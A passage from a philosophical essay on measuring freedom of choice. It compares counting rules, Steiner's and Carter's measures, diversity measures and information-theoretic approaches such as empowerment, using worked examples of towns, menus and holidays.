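The counting rule and the best-member measure can rank the same menus in opposite orders. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, imagine a diner who prefers steak to any other food. The best-member measure ranks a menu of steak alone above a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, while the counting rule ranks the longer menu higher.

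Pattanaik and Xu called their axioms plausible but the counting rule itself "naive", and they did not recommend it. Cote reports that they presented the theorem as a kind of impossibility result, a sign that conditions which seem acceptable individually have an unacceptable result when combined. They later proposed other rules, including one from 1998 under which a new option adds to freedom only if some rational person could prefer it to the existing options.

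### Which axiom is to blame?

In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu by repeating his objection that counting rules neglect people's preferences. If we only count options, a choice among three terrible ones offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones, which Sen found absurd.

This objection applies to the axiom of indifference between single-option sets. Under that axiom, one dreadful option already counts the same as one splendid option, and independence only extends this equivalence to sets of three. Another of Sen's examples counts against strict monotonicity. Sen thought that adding the option of being beheaded at dawn does not make a person freer if she already has interesting ways to live.

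Foster tested how much each axiom contributes by weakening them in turn. He first required only that a second option not reduce freedom, instead of requiring it to increase freedom. The axioms then allow just one more ranking, which gives all option sets equal freedom. He next weakened independence, so that adding the same option to two sets must preserve their order but removing it need not. This change is sensible because an excellent new option might make two unequal sets equally good. The axioms then also allow rankings that count options up to a ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of two, town B still offers more freedom than town A, but a third event would add none. All these rankings ignore how good the options are. Foster concludes that the indifference axiom is responsible for the result.

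Its defenders can reply to Sen that a believer whose only option is the pilgrimage is luckier than one whose only option is the stocks, but that neither has any choice. Cote thinks it beyond reasonable doubt that two people without any choice are equally unfree. Gekker and Piggins similarly find strict monotonicity reasonable for ranking sets by how much choice they offer, but not for saying which set a person should want. In their example, someone who has never eaten monkfish, and whose meal will be picked for her at random, might well prefer a menu without it. The reply is harder to defend when there are three options on each side, because both people then have a choice, and many would say that only the choice among splendid things gives them freedom. But a defender can still say that both have the same amount of choice and that one person's choice is worth more.

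The counting rule is value-free, but its strict monotonicity axiom excludes the view of an ascetic who thinks that a town with fewer distractions leaves its people freer. Foster shows that if we keep the other two axioms and require only that sets of one and two options be comparable, three rankings remain: more options mean more freedom, more options mean less, or all sets tie. Only strict monotonicity rules out the second ranking, which is the ascetic's. He may accept this if he is willing to say that town B offers more freedom but that its people would be better off with less. If he means that they are less free, however, adopting the axiom means siding against him.

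One could avoid these disputes by saying that S offers at least as much freedom as T only if S contains everything in T. The residents of town B then become less free when the council cancels the concert, and the believer and the merchant can both agree. But this rule cannot compare town A with town B, because neither list contains the other. Foster considers this rule severely incomplete and the counting rule profoundly arbitrary, and takes both flaws as reasons to use information about how desirable the options are.

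### Steiner's ratio

A count of what people can do takes no notice of why they cannot do the rest. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, asked whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians really has more personal liberty than an inmate of a well-appointed modern prison. The inmate may well have more to do, but guards stop him from doing a great many other things. Steiner therefore measures a person's freedom by

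F / (F + U),

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents her from performing and U is the number that other people do prevent. He thought that leaving out U would confuse freedom with ability. Kramer agrees that constraints imposed by people need separate treatment. A woman who cannot walk more than 100 metres because others assault her whenever she tries is unfree in a way that a woman with a disability is not, even if both can walk equally far.

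If the council of town A has banned a concert and a fair that would otherwise have taken place, its residents have F = 1 and U = 2, so they score 1/3. If the council of town B has closed the only road to the shrine, its residents have F = 2 and U = 1, so they score 2/3. If instead nobody has banned or closed anything, and town A just has no musicians or traders, then U is zero in both towns. The scores are 1/1 and 2/2, which are equal. Steiner's measure therefore gives the highest possible score to anyone whom nobody obstructs, however little she can do.

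The ratio also breaks the axiom of indifference between single-option sets. Two people who can each do only one thing will score 1/3 and 1/10 if others prevent the first from doing two things and the second from doing nine. Cote regards this as a decisive objection to measures that count prevented actions. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, offers a way out by arguing that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice. The axiom could then be true of freedom of choice but false of freedom. A resident of town A, for example, would have some freedom, since nobody stops her from joining the pilgrimage, but no freedom of choice.

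It is not always clear what belongs in U. If town A has no concert because its council spent the money on the pilgrims' road, did the council prevent the concert or merely fail to provide one? Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, argues that a person is unfree to do something, and not just unable, only if someone else could foreseeably have brought about a better available distribution in which she had that freedom. To fill in U on this account, we must first judge whether it would have been better to spend less on the road and more on music, and the believer and the secular resident disagree about that. Schmidt accepts that claims about unfreedom are therefore not purely descriptive. Steiner can avoid this value judgment by keeping to his own definition, on which only actions that make something impossible create unfreedom, but he still has to decide whether spending the money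 on the road made the concert impossible.

The formula itself is also open to question. Steiner justifies it on the grounds that people are freer when they can do more things and less free when others prevent them from doing more things, but Cote shows that many formulas fit this idea. Kramer, for instance, squares F in the numerator because he thinks that what people can do should count for more than what others stop them from doing. Cote objects that the exponent is arbitrary. The table compares a farmer, who can do 8 things and is prevented by others from doing 2, with a city clerk, who can do 40 and is prevented by others from doing 20.

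| Formula | Farmer | Clerk | Who is freer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F / (F + U), Steiner | 0.80 | 0.67 | Farmer |
| F / (1 + U) | 2.67 | 1.90 | Farmer |
| F − U | 6 | 20 | Clerk |
| F² / (F + U), Kramer | 6.4 | 26.7 | Clerk |

None of these formulas includes a term for the worth of an action. But someone who objects mainly to interference has a reason to prefer Steiner's, and someone who cares more about opportunity has a reason to prefer Kramer's. The choice between them can therefore favor one side in a political dispute even if it favors neither the pilgrim nor the merchant.

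### Carter's physical measure

Steiner's ratio assumes that we can count actions, and Carter thought this was its weakest point. A driver who puts her arm out of the window extends her arm, signals a turn, cools her hand and perhaps annoys a cyclist. If each description picks out a different action, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman held, she may perform infinitely many actions, and F and U can be as large as we like. Carter instead follows Donald Davidson, for whom the driver has performed one action, a bodily movement, described in several ways, so new descriptions don't add to the count.

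This creates a new difficulty, because two people can make the same movement with very different results. One person claps in her kitchen, while another claps on a mountainside and starts an avalanche. Carter wants the second person's available movement to count as giving her more freedom, so he weights each movement by the space and time that it and its foreseeable effects take up. If two available actions would produce some of the same events, he counts those events once, so someone who can fire a gun with either hand does not have the bullet's path counted twice. Because space and time are infinitely divisible, he divides them into a grid of small cells to keep the number of different actions finite. Cote wonders why he needs the grid, since we can measure a volume without assuming that space is made of discrete units.

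The measure is still Steiner's ratio, but with physical extents in place of a simple count. Suppose the fair and the concert take up 30 cells each, 20 of them shared because residents walk up the same street to both. The pilgrimage is a long walk on another road and takes up 60 cells. In town B, where the council has closed that road, the free actions cover 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 cells and the prevented one covers 60, so the score is 40/100 = 0.4. In town A, where the council has banned the concert and the fair, the free action covers 60 cells and the prevented ones cover 40, so the score is 0.6. Town B had twice town A's score when we counted actions, but town A now scores higher because the pilgrimage takes up more cells than the fair and the concert together.

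Carter holds that this measure takes no ethical side. The pilgrimage covers 60 cells whether it brings people closer to God or achieves nothing, and two people who disagree about its worth can still agree on its length. The measure is certainly value-free. Whether it is neutral depends on whether neutrality applies to the effects of a state's action, its aims or its justification, which Garnett leaves open. A council that tried to keep its citizens' scores high would protect long journeys ahead of silent prayer in a small room, even though it had no opinion about either. It would be neutral in its aims but not in its effects, and a hermit could reasonably complain, much as others might ask why physics should decide how much an action counts.

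Carter also counts the sets of actions that a person can perform together. Nobody can physically stop every citizen of a dictatorship from shouting an insult at the government, but a citizen who does so cannot then go home and carry on with her life. The victim of a mugging can keep her money or her life but not both. Suppose a resident of town B can sing a rude song about the council in the morning and go to the concert in the evening. She can do neither, either one, or both, which makes four possible days. If the council locks up anyone who sings, she can no longer do both, so three of the four remain. Counting single actions would still give her two out of two, as if the threat had made no difference to her freedom. Someone who agrees with Steiner that a threat does not make the song impossible can therefore still say that the threat makes the singer less free overall.

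This also answers Taylor's traffic-light example. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves almost all her possible combinations of actions open, while a government that imprisons people for praying removes every combination in which someone prays and then remains free for the next few years. Britain can therefore count as freer than communist Albania without anyone having to say that prayer matters more than driving. But this answer depends on the punishment. If the Albanian government had enforced its ban with a trivial fine, the ban would have removed few combinations, and Taylor would presumably still have thought it worse than the traffic lights.

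Counting combinations might seem to count the same action twice. The rude song appears once by itself and again with the concert, so an action gains weight from each other action it can be combined with. A defender might say that these are different days and should be counted separately. Carter's rule about overlaps could remove the repetition, but applying it to combinations would remove too much. Once the song and the concert have each been counted, a day that includes both covers no new cells, so losing that day would not lower the resident's total, and the measure would again fail to reflect the threat.

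Carter claims that his scores have meaningful ratios, because space and time have natural units that we can add up. Cote replies that we can measure people's incomes exactly without learning whether someone with twice the income is twice as happy, and that freedom may likewise depend on physical extent without being proportional to it. The hundredth square mile a person can walk in might add less freedom than the first. If Carter uses "freedom" to mean the extent of available action, the ratios are meaningful by definition, but Cote finds it hard to believe that people use the word that way.

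Nobody could carry out these measurements for a whole population, so Carter suggests indicators that should roughly agree with them. One is the market value of a person's possessions and skills, because people with more money can usually do more. He would combine it with scores for different types of freedom, drawn from a list not chosen by moral importance. Cote doubts that this combination makes sense, because the types of freedom already include the freedom to use one's possessions, and Carter gives no good reason for multiplying the two numbers rather than adding them. Using prices also makes the measurement depend on other people's values again. A relic is expensive in a devout country and nearly worthless in a secular one, so its owner would seem freer in the first, even if it takes up the same space in both.

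### How securely an option is open

Carter treats the freedom to do any particular thing as all or nothing, since others either prevent it or do not. He uses probability to estimate how much freedom a person has overall. On his indicators, a type of freedom scores lower the more likely someone is to limit its exercise. If town B's council breaks up half of all concerts, the freedom to attend concerts should count for less than if it broke up none.

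Cote wants to include probability in the option set itself. He takes up Berlin's remark that freedom depends partly on how easy or difficult each possibility is to realise, and gives each option a degree of accessibility instead of listing it as present or absent. With the unreliable buses, a resident of town B might have access to the fair to degree 1 and to the concert to degree 0.5. If we just added the degrees, she would score 1.5 instead of 2.

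Accessibility in Cote's sense also depends on strength of will. He describes an experiment by the psychologists Mann and Ward in which dieters had a milkshake to drink after a demanding mental task. Those in a room with food on display drank twice as much as those in a room with scales and books about dieting. The milkshake was equally available in both rooms, but keeping to the diet was harder in the room with food. To judge how hard it was, we need to know what the dieters had resolved to do, but not whether dieting is good for them. A theorist who thinks that only other people can make someone unfree will object that temptation belongs in a different measure.

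Probability does not capture every way an option can be insecure. In one town, the mayor could cancel the concert at will, but he loves music and never will. In another, a charter protects the concert, and only a vote of the residents could remove it. Both concerts are almost certain to go ahead, yet many philosophers, especially in the republican tradition, hold that people who depend on the mayor's goodwill are less free. Schmidt rejects this view because he thinks an unused power to interfere makes no one unfree. Cote has constructed what he describes as the first measure of freedom that accounts for how robustly options are available. It requires a way to determine how much the world would have to change before an option disappeared.

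Such distances can be defined without reference to what is good, but someone has to decide which changes are large. A republican will say that the mayor might lose his taste for music tomorrow, whereas abolishing the charter would take a political upheaval. A musician who has known the mayor for thirty years and has seen how her neighbours vote may think that the mayor losing his taste for music would be the larger change.

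## Telling options apart: individuation and variety

Town A scores 1 and town B scores 2 because town A's council lists the pilgrimage as a single event. Suppose the priest of town A prints his own programme with four entries: a vigil at dawn, a walk to the shrine, a washing at the spring and an offering at the altar. Residents may take part in any of these rites. Nothing in the town has changed, but it now has four options to town B's two, so by the counting rule its residents are freer. The wool merchant can reply that the fair has forty stalls, so with the concert town B has 41 options to town A's four.

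Philosophers call deciding what counts as one option and what counts as two *individuation*. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't settle how to do this, because it takes a list of options as given. Their axioms apply equally to both programmes, and on the priest's programme town A no longer offers a single-option set.

The finest possible description would give every town infinitely many options, because a pilgrim can set out at six o'clock or a second later, and can stop to pray at any point along the road. The coarsest gives every town exactly one option, "spend the day somehow". Any useful count lies between these extremes, so someone has to choose which differences to count. The priest's trick doesn't work on Carter's physical measure, since a new programme doesn't change how much space the pilgrimage takes up, but this is only because Carter has already chosen physical extent as the difference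 that counts.

### Why variety seems to matter

Even people who agree on a list of options may object to counting them. Garnett takes an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that someone free to become a pitcher or a poet is freer than someone free to become a pitcher or a shortstop. Each person has two options, but pitcher and shortstop are both baseball positions.

Pattanaik and Xu used a similar example against their own rule. The axiom of indifference between single-option sets implies that {train} and {blue car} offer the same freedom. The axiom of independence implies that adding a red car to both leaves them tied, so {train, red car} offers no more freedom than {blue car, red car}. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains that they blamed independence for this result. The red car adds a lot to {train} and very little to {blue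 car}, so adding the same option to two sets need not preserve a tie.

Garnett imagines choosing a can of Coke from a fridge that holds fifty identical cans, or from one that holds five hundred. The second fridge offers ten times as many options, but hardly anyone would care which fridge they got. He suggests that anyone who does slightly prefer the fuller one may do so because its cans stand in a greater variety of places.

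A defender of counting could say that variety affects only the specific value of freedoms, the worth of being free to do particular things. The freedom to eat beans is worth less to someone who has eaten nothing else for a month, and a measure that valued each freedom in its context would already reflect this. Garnett replies that variety does not always make a freedom more valuable, since a collector may want a thing because it closely resembles what he already owns. More importantly, most of the reasons that liberals give for neutrality also directly support having varied options. One such reason is that people are fallible. Someone who is sure that the blue car is the best way to travel might be wrong, and a train is better insurance against that mistake than a red car. Similarly, if a state allows only heterosexual marriage but prints the licences in many fonts and layouts, its citizens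 have many marriage options, but they will learn little from each other's ways of living, and gay couples cannot live well by their own lights. These arguments do not depend on how valuable anyone thinks a particular option is, so Garnett counts variety towards the non-specific value of freedom.

Carter has tried to show that a physical measure would capture most of this variety anyway. Someone who can buy a second brand of washing powder gains much less freedom from it than from the first, because she could already wash her clothes. If the brands work equally well, the only new action is taking the second one off the shelf, so a choice of 21 brands need not offer three times as much freedom as a choice of seven. Kramer objected that Carter loses this result by counting combinations of actions, because washing one's clothes is counted once with buying Persil and again with buying Daz. Carter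 accepted the objection and said he would like to think the fault lay in his formula.

A better formula would not deal with Garnett's next example. One restaurant lists fifty kinds of wine and another lists fifty merlots, all equally strong and expensive. To exclude later consequences, suppose the customers are prisoners choosing their last drink before execution. Drinking a Chianti has almost the same physical effects as drinking a merlot, but the first list is much more varied. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* raises the more general objection that variety depends on how significantly options differ, and significance is a matter of value, so a purely empirical measure seems unable to capture variety.

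### Adding up attributes

The economists Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, proposed a way to measure variety that they developed partly for deciding which species to conserve. Each option has certain attributes, and each attribute f has a weight λ(f), which is zero or more and represents its importance. The variety of an option set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ(f) over all attributes f that at least one option in S has.

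An attribute counts once, however many options share it. A new option therefore adds only the weights of the attributes that no existing option has. It never adds more to a set of options than it would to a smaller set inside it.

Suppose the options are a red car, a blue car and a red train. An ordinary traveller gives a weight of 5 each to being a car and running on rails, and a weight of 1 each to being blue and being red. Each vehicle scores 6 by itself, so the train and the blue car tie. Adding the red car to each breaks the tie. The two cars score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, because "car" counts only once, while the red car and the train score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. The formula therefore does not satisfy independence, which Pattanaik and Xu suggested giving up.

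Another traveller lives in a city where one faction wears red and the other blue, and people declare their allegiance by the colour of the vehicle they ride in. She gives each colour a weight of 5 and each type of vehicle a weight of 1.

| Option set | Ordinary traveller | Traveller in the divided city |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, red train | 11 | 7 |
| Blue car, red car | 7 | 11 |
| Blue car, red train | 12 | 12 |

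Both travellers have used the formula correctly, and each vehicle on its own still scores 6 for both of them. They disagree about which pair is more varied because they care about different attributes.

The formula also changes the dispute over the priest's programme. Suppose the concert and the fair score 9 each and share no attributes, so town B scores 18. Each of the four rites also scores 9 by itself, but part of that score comes from an attribute they all share, being an act of worship. The secular resident gives worship a weight of 8 and the distinctive character of each rite a weight of 1, so town A scores 8 + (4 × 1) = 12. The priest gives worship a weight of 2 and the distinctive character of each rite a weight of 7, so town A scores 2 + (4 × 7) = 30. It no longer matters whether a programme lists the pilgrimage once or four times, as long as the single entry has all the attributes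 of the four rites. The secular resident and the priest still disagree about which town offers more, but their disagreement is now about the weights.

In *Diversity*, a later survey chapter, Nehring and Puppe include every attribute "deemed relevant" in the context, but leave open who decides what is relevant. They describe one way to derive the attributes' weights from preferences. If a person can rank lotteries over whole option sets, and her ranking meets certain conditions, it determines a weight for every attribute. One condition is that she never prefers a lottery that makes every attribute less likely to be present. The weights then reflect her own preferences, so the believer's weights will differ from the secular resident's. Using these weights is less partisan than using someone's true reward function, because they rate kinds of difference rather than whole ways of spending the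 day, but the measure still depends on what somebody cares about.

An existing classification can also determine which attributes count. A biologist who allows only taxonomic attributes will group whales with rhinoceroses, as mammals, and treat sharks as different. If she also counts living in the ocean, whales become similar to sharks too. Garnett allows that biologists may have objective reasons to prefer one classification to another, but he thinks that classifications of human action always reflect practical interests. Sorting jobs by first letter would group pitchers with poets rather than with shortstops. Nobody uses this classification to choose a career, because a job's spelling doesn't affect what people want from it.

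The number of possible attributes makes some selection unavoidable. Nehring and Puppe identify an attribute with the set of options that have it, so n options allow 2ⁿ − 1 attributes, or 1,023 for ten options. They suggest keeping only families of attributes that form a sensible pattern, such as ranges of weight, which would exclude an attribute like "weighs an odd number of grams". Few people would object to that exclusion, but a priest would object to a simplification that gave the rites of a pilgrimage no relevant attributes of their own.

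### Measuring distances between options

It would be less work to ask only how different each pair of options is, since ten options form just 45 pairs. Several authors have tried to build a measure of variety from these pairwise differences. Van Hees reviews their proposals and finds problems with all of them.

Eckehard Rosenbaum proposed measuring the freedom a set of options offers by the distance between its two most different members. If political opinions lie on a scale from left to right, then by this measure a country that permits only the two most extreme opinions offers as much freedom of speech as one that permits every opinion, and more than one that bans only the far right. Marlies Ahlert's measure, which looks at the whole region that a set of options spans, has the same consequence. She accepted it for free speech, arguing that the extreme opinions mainly determine how much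 freedom of speech there is.

In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu sorted options into groups whose members are all similar to each other, and counted the fewest groups needed to include every option. This works well for the cars, which form one group. But it treats any two options as either similar or not, so {blue train, red bus} scores the same as {blue train, red wine}, although a bus is much more like a train than a glass of wine is.

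Van Hees then asks whether we could keep the counting rule's axioms but make independence sensitive to distance. His revised axiom has two parts. If two sets rank equally and we add the same option to both, the set that is further from the new option then ranks higher. If one set already ranks higher and is at least as far from the new option as the other set is, it still ranks higher after we add the option to both. To apply the axiom, we need to define an option's distance from a set, and the obvious choice is its distance from the set's nearest member.

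This leads to a contradiction. Suppose four holidays in Greece differ only in length, lasting one, two, three and four weeks. Indifference between single-option sets implies that {1} ties with {4}.

- Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from {1} and one week away from {4}, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Now add the two-week holiday. It is one week away from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}.
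- Start again, but add the two-week holiday first. It is further from {4}, so {2, 4} offers more than {1, 2}. Now add the three-week holiday, which is one week away from the nearest member of each set. This time {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}.

The result therefore depends on the order in which we add the holidays, and no ranking can satisfy both conclusions. Using the distance to the furthest member leads to a similar contradiction, and so does a mixture of the nearest and furthest distances if we make the axiom slightly stronger. The average distance and the sum of the distances avoid this contradiction, but they overvalue near-duplicates. Suppose a travel agent already offers holidays of 7 and 21 days. A 14-day holiday is 7 days away from each, so its distances sum to 14. A 6-day holiday is 1 day away from the first and 15 from the second, so its distances sum to 16. If a bigger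 sum means more freedom, the agent should add the 6-day holiday, even though it barely differs from the 7-day one. Van Hees proves that no ranking based on the sum or the average can meet the modest requirement that near-duplicates never add more freedom than clearly different options do.

He does not conclude that variety is impossible to measure. One can weaken the independence axiom further, as Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu have done, or start from the options' attributes, as Nehring and Puppe do. Starting from attributes can capture differences in variety that the distances between pairs of options miss. Nehring and Puppe prove this with strings of zeros and ones, which we can read as holidays that may or may not be abroad, by the sea, guided or in winter. Suppose one travel agent offers a holiday with none of these features, a guided winter holiday, a guided holiday abroad and a guided holiday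 by the sea. Another offers the first three, but replaces the last with an unguided winter holiday abroad. Within each agent's selection, every pair of holidays differs in exactly two features. But the first selection is more varied, because it includes holidays with and without each of the four features, while the second has nothing by the sea.

All these measures take the distances or attributes as given. We can measure the distance between a two-week holiday and a three-week one in days, but we have no similar way to measure how far a pilgrimage is from a concert.

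### Sugden's case against measuring opportunity

Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, concludes from problems of this kind that no measure can capture the freedom that liberals in John Stuart Mill's tradition value. Mill valued individuality, people's development of their own characters and ways of living, and so he valued options that other people would not think of wanting. One can set out Sugden's argument in four steps:

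1. Anyone who measures opportunity must impose a conceptual scheme on the options, a way of dividing them up and comparing them.
2. Unless this scheme is arbitrary, it must rest on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose.
3. An original person may want things that these assumptions leave out.
4. So every measure that is not arbitrary is biased against originality.

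Suppose a resident of town A walks the pilgrims' road every year only to draw the lichens on its old milestones, and the council replaces the milestones with clean posts. She has lost her only reason for going, but a list of options based on what people normally want from a feast day would show no loss, because all four rites are still open to her. The council could add lichens to the list once it heard about her, but the list would still omit unusual interests that the council hadn't anticipated.

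The priest's programme makes the first premise hard to deny. The second looks more doubtful, because Carter divides up options by the space and time they occupy, and this seems neither arbitrary nor based on what people want. Sugden accepts that Carter has a coherent measure of how much someone can change the world. But it measures change from one perspective, in which the world changes to the extent that physical objects move. "But why privilege physics?" he asks, and mentions the perspectives of the biologist and the artist. A biologist might say that a late frost has transformed a field by killing every seed in it, though almost nothing has moved. An artist might say the same of a grey hall that someone has painted yellow. Sugden thinks we should choose a perspective for measuring opportunity by its relevance to opportunity, and he sees no reason why this should favour physics.

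Carter replies that Sugden has confused value-neutrality with value-independence, a distinction Carter draws in *Value-freeness and Value-neutrality in the Analysis of Political Concepts* (2015). According to Garnett, Carter admits that he chose the physical measure for ethical reasons, and that these reasons, autonomy and progress, are much the same as Mill's. The measure is therefore not value-independent, but it can still be value-neutral. Carter thinks Sugden has asked for a detachment that no measure could have.

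Garnett thinks that this reply may miss Sugden's point. Sugden relies on ethical reasons for valuing opportunity, so he is unlikely to demand a measure that appeals to none. Garnett reads him as saying that Mill's own values give Mill's followers good reason to want a measure that nobody could construct. If we value opportunity because people may discover new ways to live, we can't know in advance which disputes about value those discoveries will raise, so the measure would have to be neutral in every conceivable dispute. No measure can be, because deciding what to measure and what to ignore always favours some outlooks over others.

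Garnett answers that reasons for valuing opportunity are always reasons for valuing it under a particular understanding of what it is. If people disagree about how to understand it, they can ask which understanding best fits those reasons. Carter claims that the physical understanding fits best. Garnett considers this claim contestable, but anyone who contests it is arguing about which measure is best and no longer arguing that measurement is impossible.

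This answers the claim of impossibility well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of bias. The milestones take up very little space, so replacing them with posts hardly changes the lichen-lover's score on Carter's measure, and Garnett's argument gives her no reason to think the change should be so small. It is also unclear that Mill's reasons support a physical measure. The train was better insurance than the red car because it would serve a mistaken traveller differently, however much space it took up. A biased measure can still be useful. A council that knew its list left out unusual interests could treat the scores as rough guidance and ask people before replacing the milestones.

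Sugden later proposed doing without lists of options. In the abstract of *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), he argues that measures of what an option set contains miss the open-ended kinds of opportunity that liberals should value. He suggests framing questions of fair distribution in terms of real income, or income adjusted for prices. This is attractive because a resident can spend her money on lichen books without having to tell the council that this is an option. But money will not bring back the milestones, and someone still has to choose the basket of goods whose prices determine how much her income is worth.

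### Three claims that cannot all stand

Garnett agrees with Sugden that judgements of variety depend on values, and this creates a problem for his own argument that variety matters. He finds good reasons for each of three claims:

1. The reasons for neutrality are reasons to value freedom non-specifically, whatever it is freedom to do.
2. The non-specific value of an option set depends on how varied the set is.
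3. Judgements about variety are value-laden.

According to the first claim, we should appeal to non-specific value to avoid taking sides about what is good. But according to the other two, working out non-specific value requires judgements that depend on what people find important. If the demand for neutrality is strict, the three claims are inconsistent, and a liberal cannot accept all three.

One response is to accept that the demand is limited. A council would then refuse to judge whether a pilgrimage is better than a concert, but would still use its own general outlook to judge how different they are. Garnett calls this a moderate perfectionism and thinks it reasonable. He imagines a dictator who at first permits only the freedoms he considers valuable, and later permits a wide range of others. The dictator still decides what counts as a wide range, but his subjects are almost certainly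 better off by liberal standards.

An extreme anti-perfectionist would instead reject the second claim and say that non-specific value depends only on the quantity of freedom. This keeps judgements of variety out of the measure completely. But the problem of the five hundred cans of Coke then returns, and she still has to tell the priest how many options his programme contains.

Garnett prefers a compromise in which non-specific value depends on both variety and quantity. The stronger the reasons for neutrality, the more weight quantity gets. Including quantity guards against relying too much on one way of classifying options, but how much it helps depends on how the options are counted. A council that groups all rites together when it judges variety may well count them as one option too.

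The first way out is more attractive if people agree more about similarity than about worth, and Garnett argues that they often do. For example, two people can agree that the freedom to use a contraceptive or have an abortion covers a wider range than the freedom to use a contraceptive from either of two packets, while disagreeing radically about which pair contains the more valuable freedoms. He says that judgements of variety come from general interests that most people share, whereas judgements of worth come from particular, contested moral views. A state can therefore treat its citizens largely neutrally by giving them varied options, even though its idea of variety is not free of values.

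The example shows that judgements of similarity can be independent of judgements of worth. But the two packets are nearly identical, so people of almost any outlook will rank these pairs in the same order. People are less likely to agree when the options in both pairs really differ. Suppose a third town offers pilgrimages to the shrines of two saints, while town B offers its concert and fair. The secular resident may see the pilgrimages as two long walks that end at an altar, and think town B offers far more variety. The believer may see them as two ways of approaching God, one for penitents and one for the sick, and think of concerts and fairs as two forms of the same worldly distraction. They disagree about similarity because of their religious views.

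How much this matters depends on which comparisons the measure has to make. Both residents can agree that a town with a pilgrimage and a concert is more varied than a town with two performances of the same concert, and a partial ranking could include every comparison on which they agree. It could not rank the third town against town B. Nehring and Puppe's formula would rank them, but only after someone decided how much weight to give the difference between two saints.

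## Control measured as information

A resident of town B who sets out for the concert ends up at the fair half the time because of the unreliable buses. A list of her options still shows two, although her choice does little to determine where she spends the day. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study, among other things, how much a noisy telephone line can carry, offers a way to measure how little. To apply it to control, we treat an action as a message and the later state of the world as the signal received. The more an observer can tell about the result from knowing the action, the more the action determined it.

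### Mutual information and channel capacity

The entropy formula in Rehn's value freedom also measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about a result S. Write H(S) for this uncertainty. It is 0 bits for a result that is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely results and 2 bits for four. Let H(S|A) be the uncertainty about the result that remains, on average, once the observer learns which action A the agent took. The *mutual information* between action and result is the difference:

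I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

The measure is zero if the result never varies, since there is nothing to learn, and also if the result varies but the action makes no difference to it. A prisoner whose cell door never opens and one whose door opens and shuts at random both score zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so someone who always goes to the fair scores zero even if she could go to the concert. To measure what she could do, we take the largest mutual information possible across all ways of choosing between the actions. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*.

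Suppose an agent has four actions that lead with certainty to four different results. The capacity is highest when she takes each action a quarter of the time. Then H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is 0, so she scores 2 bits. With two actions and two certain results she scores 1 bit. If each of the two results comes out wrong one time in ten, H(S) is still 1 bit, but an observer who knows the action remains unsure of the result:

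H(S|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The score is therefore about 0.53 bits, so an error rate of one in ten removes almost half of the agent's control. If the result were wrong every time, the score would return to 1 bit, because she could produce either result by choosing the opposite action.

Town A offers one event and scores 0 bits. Town B scores 1 bit with good buses and about 0.32 bits with unreliable ones, which a resident would reach by setting out for the concert two times in five. The unreliable buses lower the score equally for everybody, whereas by the best-member measure they don't lower the believer's score at all.

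### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who study artificial and biological agents, proposed channel capacity as a general measure of control and called it *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent when the world is in state r is

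E(r) = the largest value of I(S; A | r) over all ways of choosing A,

where A is an action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the quantity as measuring the options that are both available and visible to an organism. An action with effects that the agent can never perceive adds nothing.

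The formula has no term for a goal or reward, so the same calculation applies to money in a bank account, rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. Its inventors hoped it would help explain how animals behave when they have no particular task, though Salge and colleagues say the evidence for this is inconclusive.

The first demonstration used a maze in which the agent could move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it was. Its sensors registered only its location. Over five steps it had 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of moves, but many ended on the same square. When each action has only one possible result, as in this maze, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. It therefore ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, if we count distinguishable results instead of listed items, so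 that ten tickets to the same concert count once. The priest of town A can't raise the town's score by reprinting his programme, but if the residents' sensors distinguish his four rites, the town scores 2 bits and overtakes town B.

Empowerment can also depend on what an agent knows. Suppose two unmarked buses leave the square in town B, one for the concert and one for the fair, and the drivers swap routes at random each morning. On any given day, a resident's choice of bus fully determines where she goes, which gives 1 bit. If neither she nor an observer knows which bus is which, the observer can infer nothing from her choice about where she will end up, which gives 0 bits. As Salge and colleagues explain, one can calculate empowerment with or without knowledge of the current state, and more knowledge never lowers average empowerment. Whoever applies the measure has to decide whether ignorance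 reduces the resident's control or only her ability to use it.

### Freedom in games

Other people appear in this calculation only as part of the agent's surroundings. In *Measuring Freedom in Games*, Rommeswinkel (2021) uses mutual information to measure freedom where people's choices affect one another. He imagines a policy maker who must rank institutions without knowing what anybody wants. For each institution, she knows the rules of the interaction and how likely people in each role are to follow each strategy, or complete plan of action. Rommeswinkel calls the rules and these probabilities together a *process* and states six axioms about how she ranks processes.

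Three of the axioms are fairly routine. Her ranking is complete and transitive, small changes in behaviour don't make it jump, and she is indifferent between processes that connect people's strategies to their outcomes in the same way. The other three produce most of the result:

- *Lottery Independence* applies when only chance determines the outcomes. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both. She therefore ranks lotteries by their expected value.
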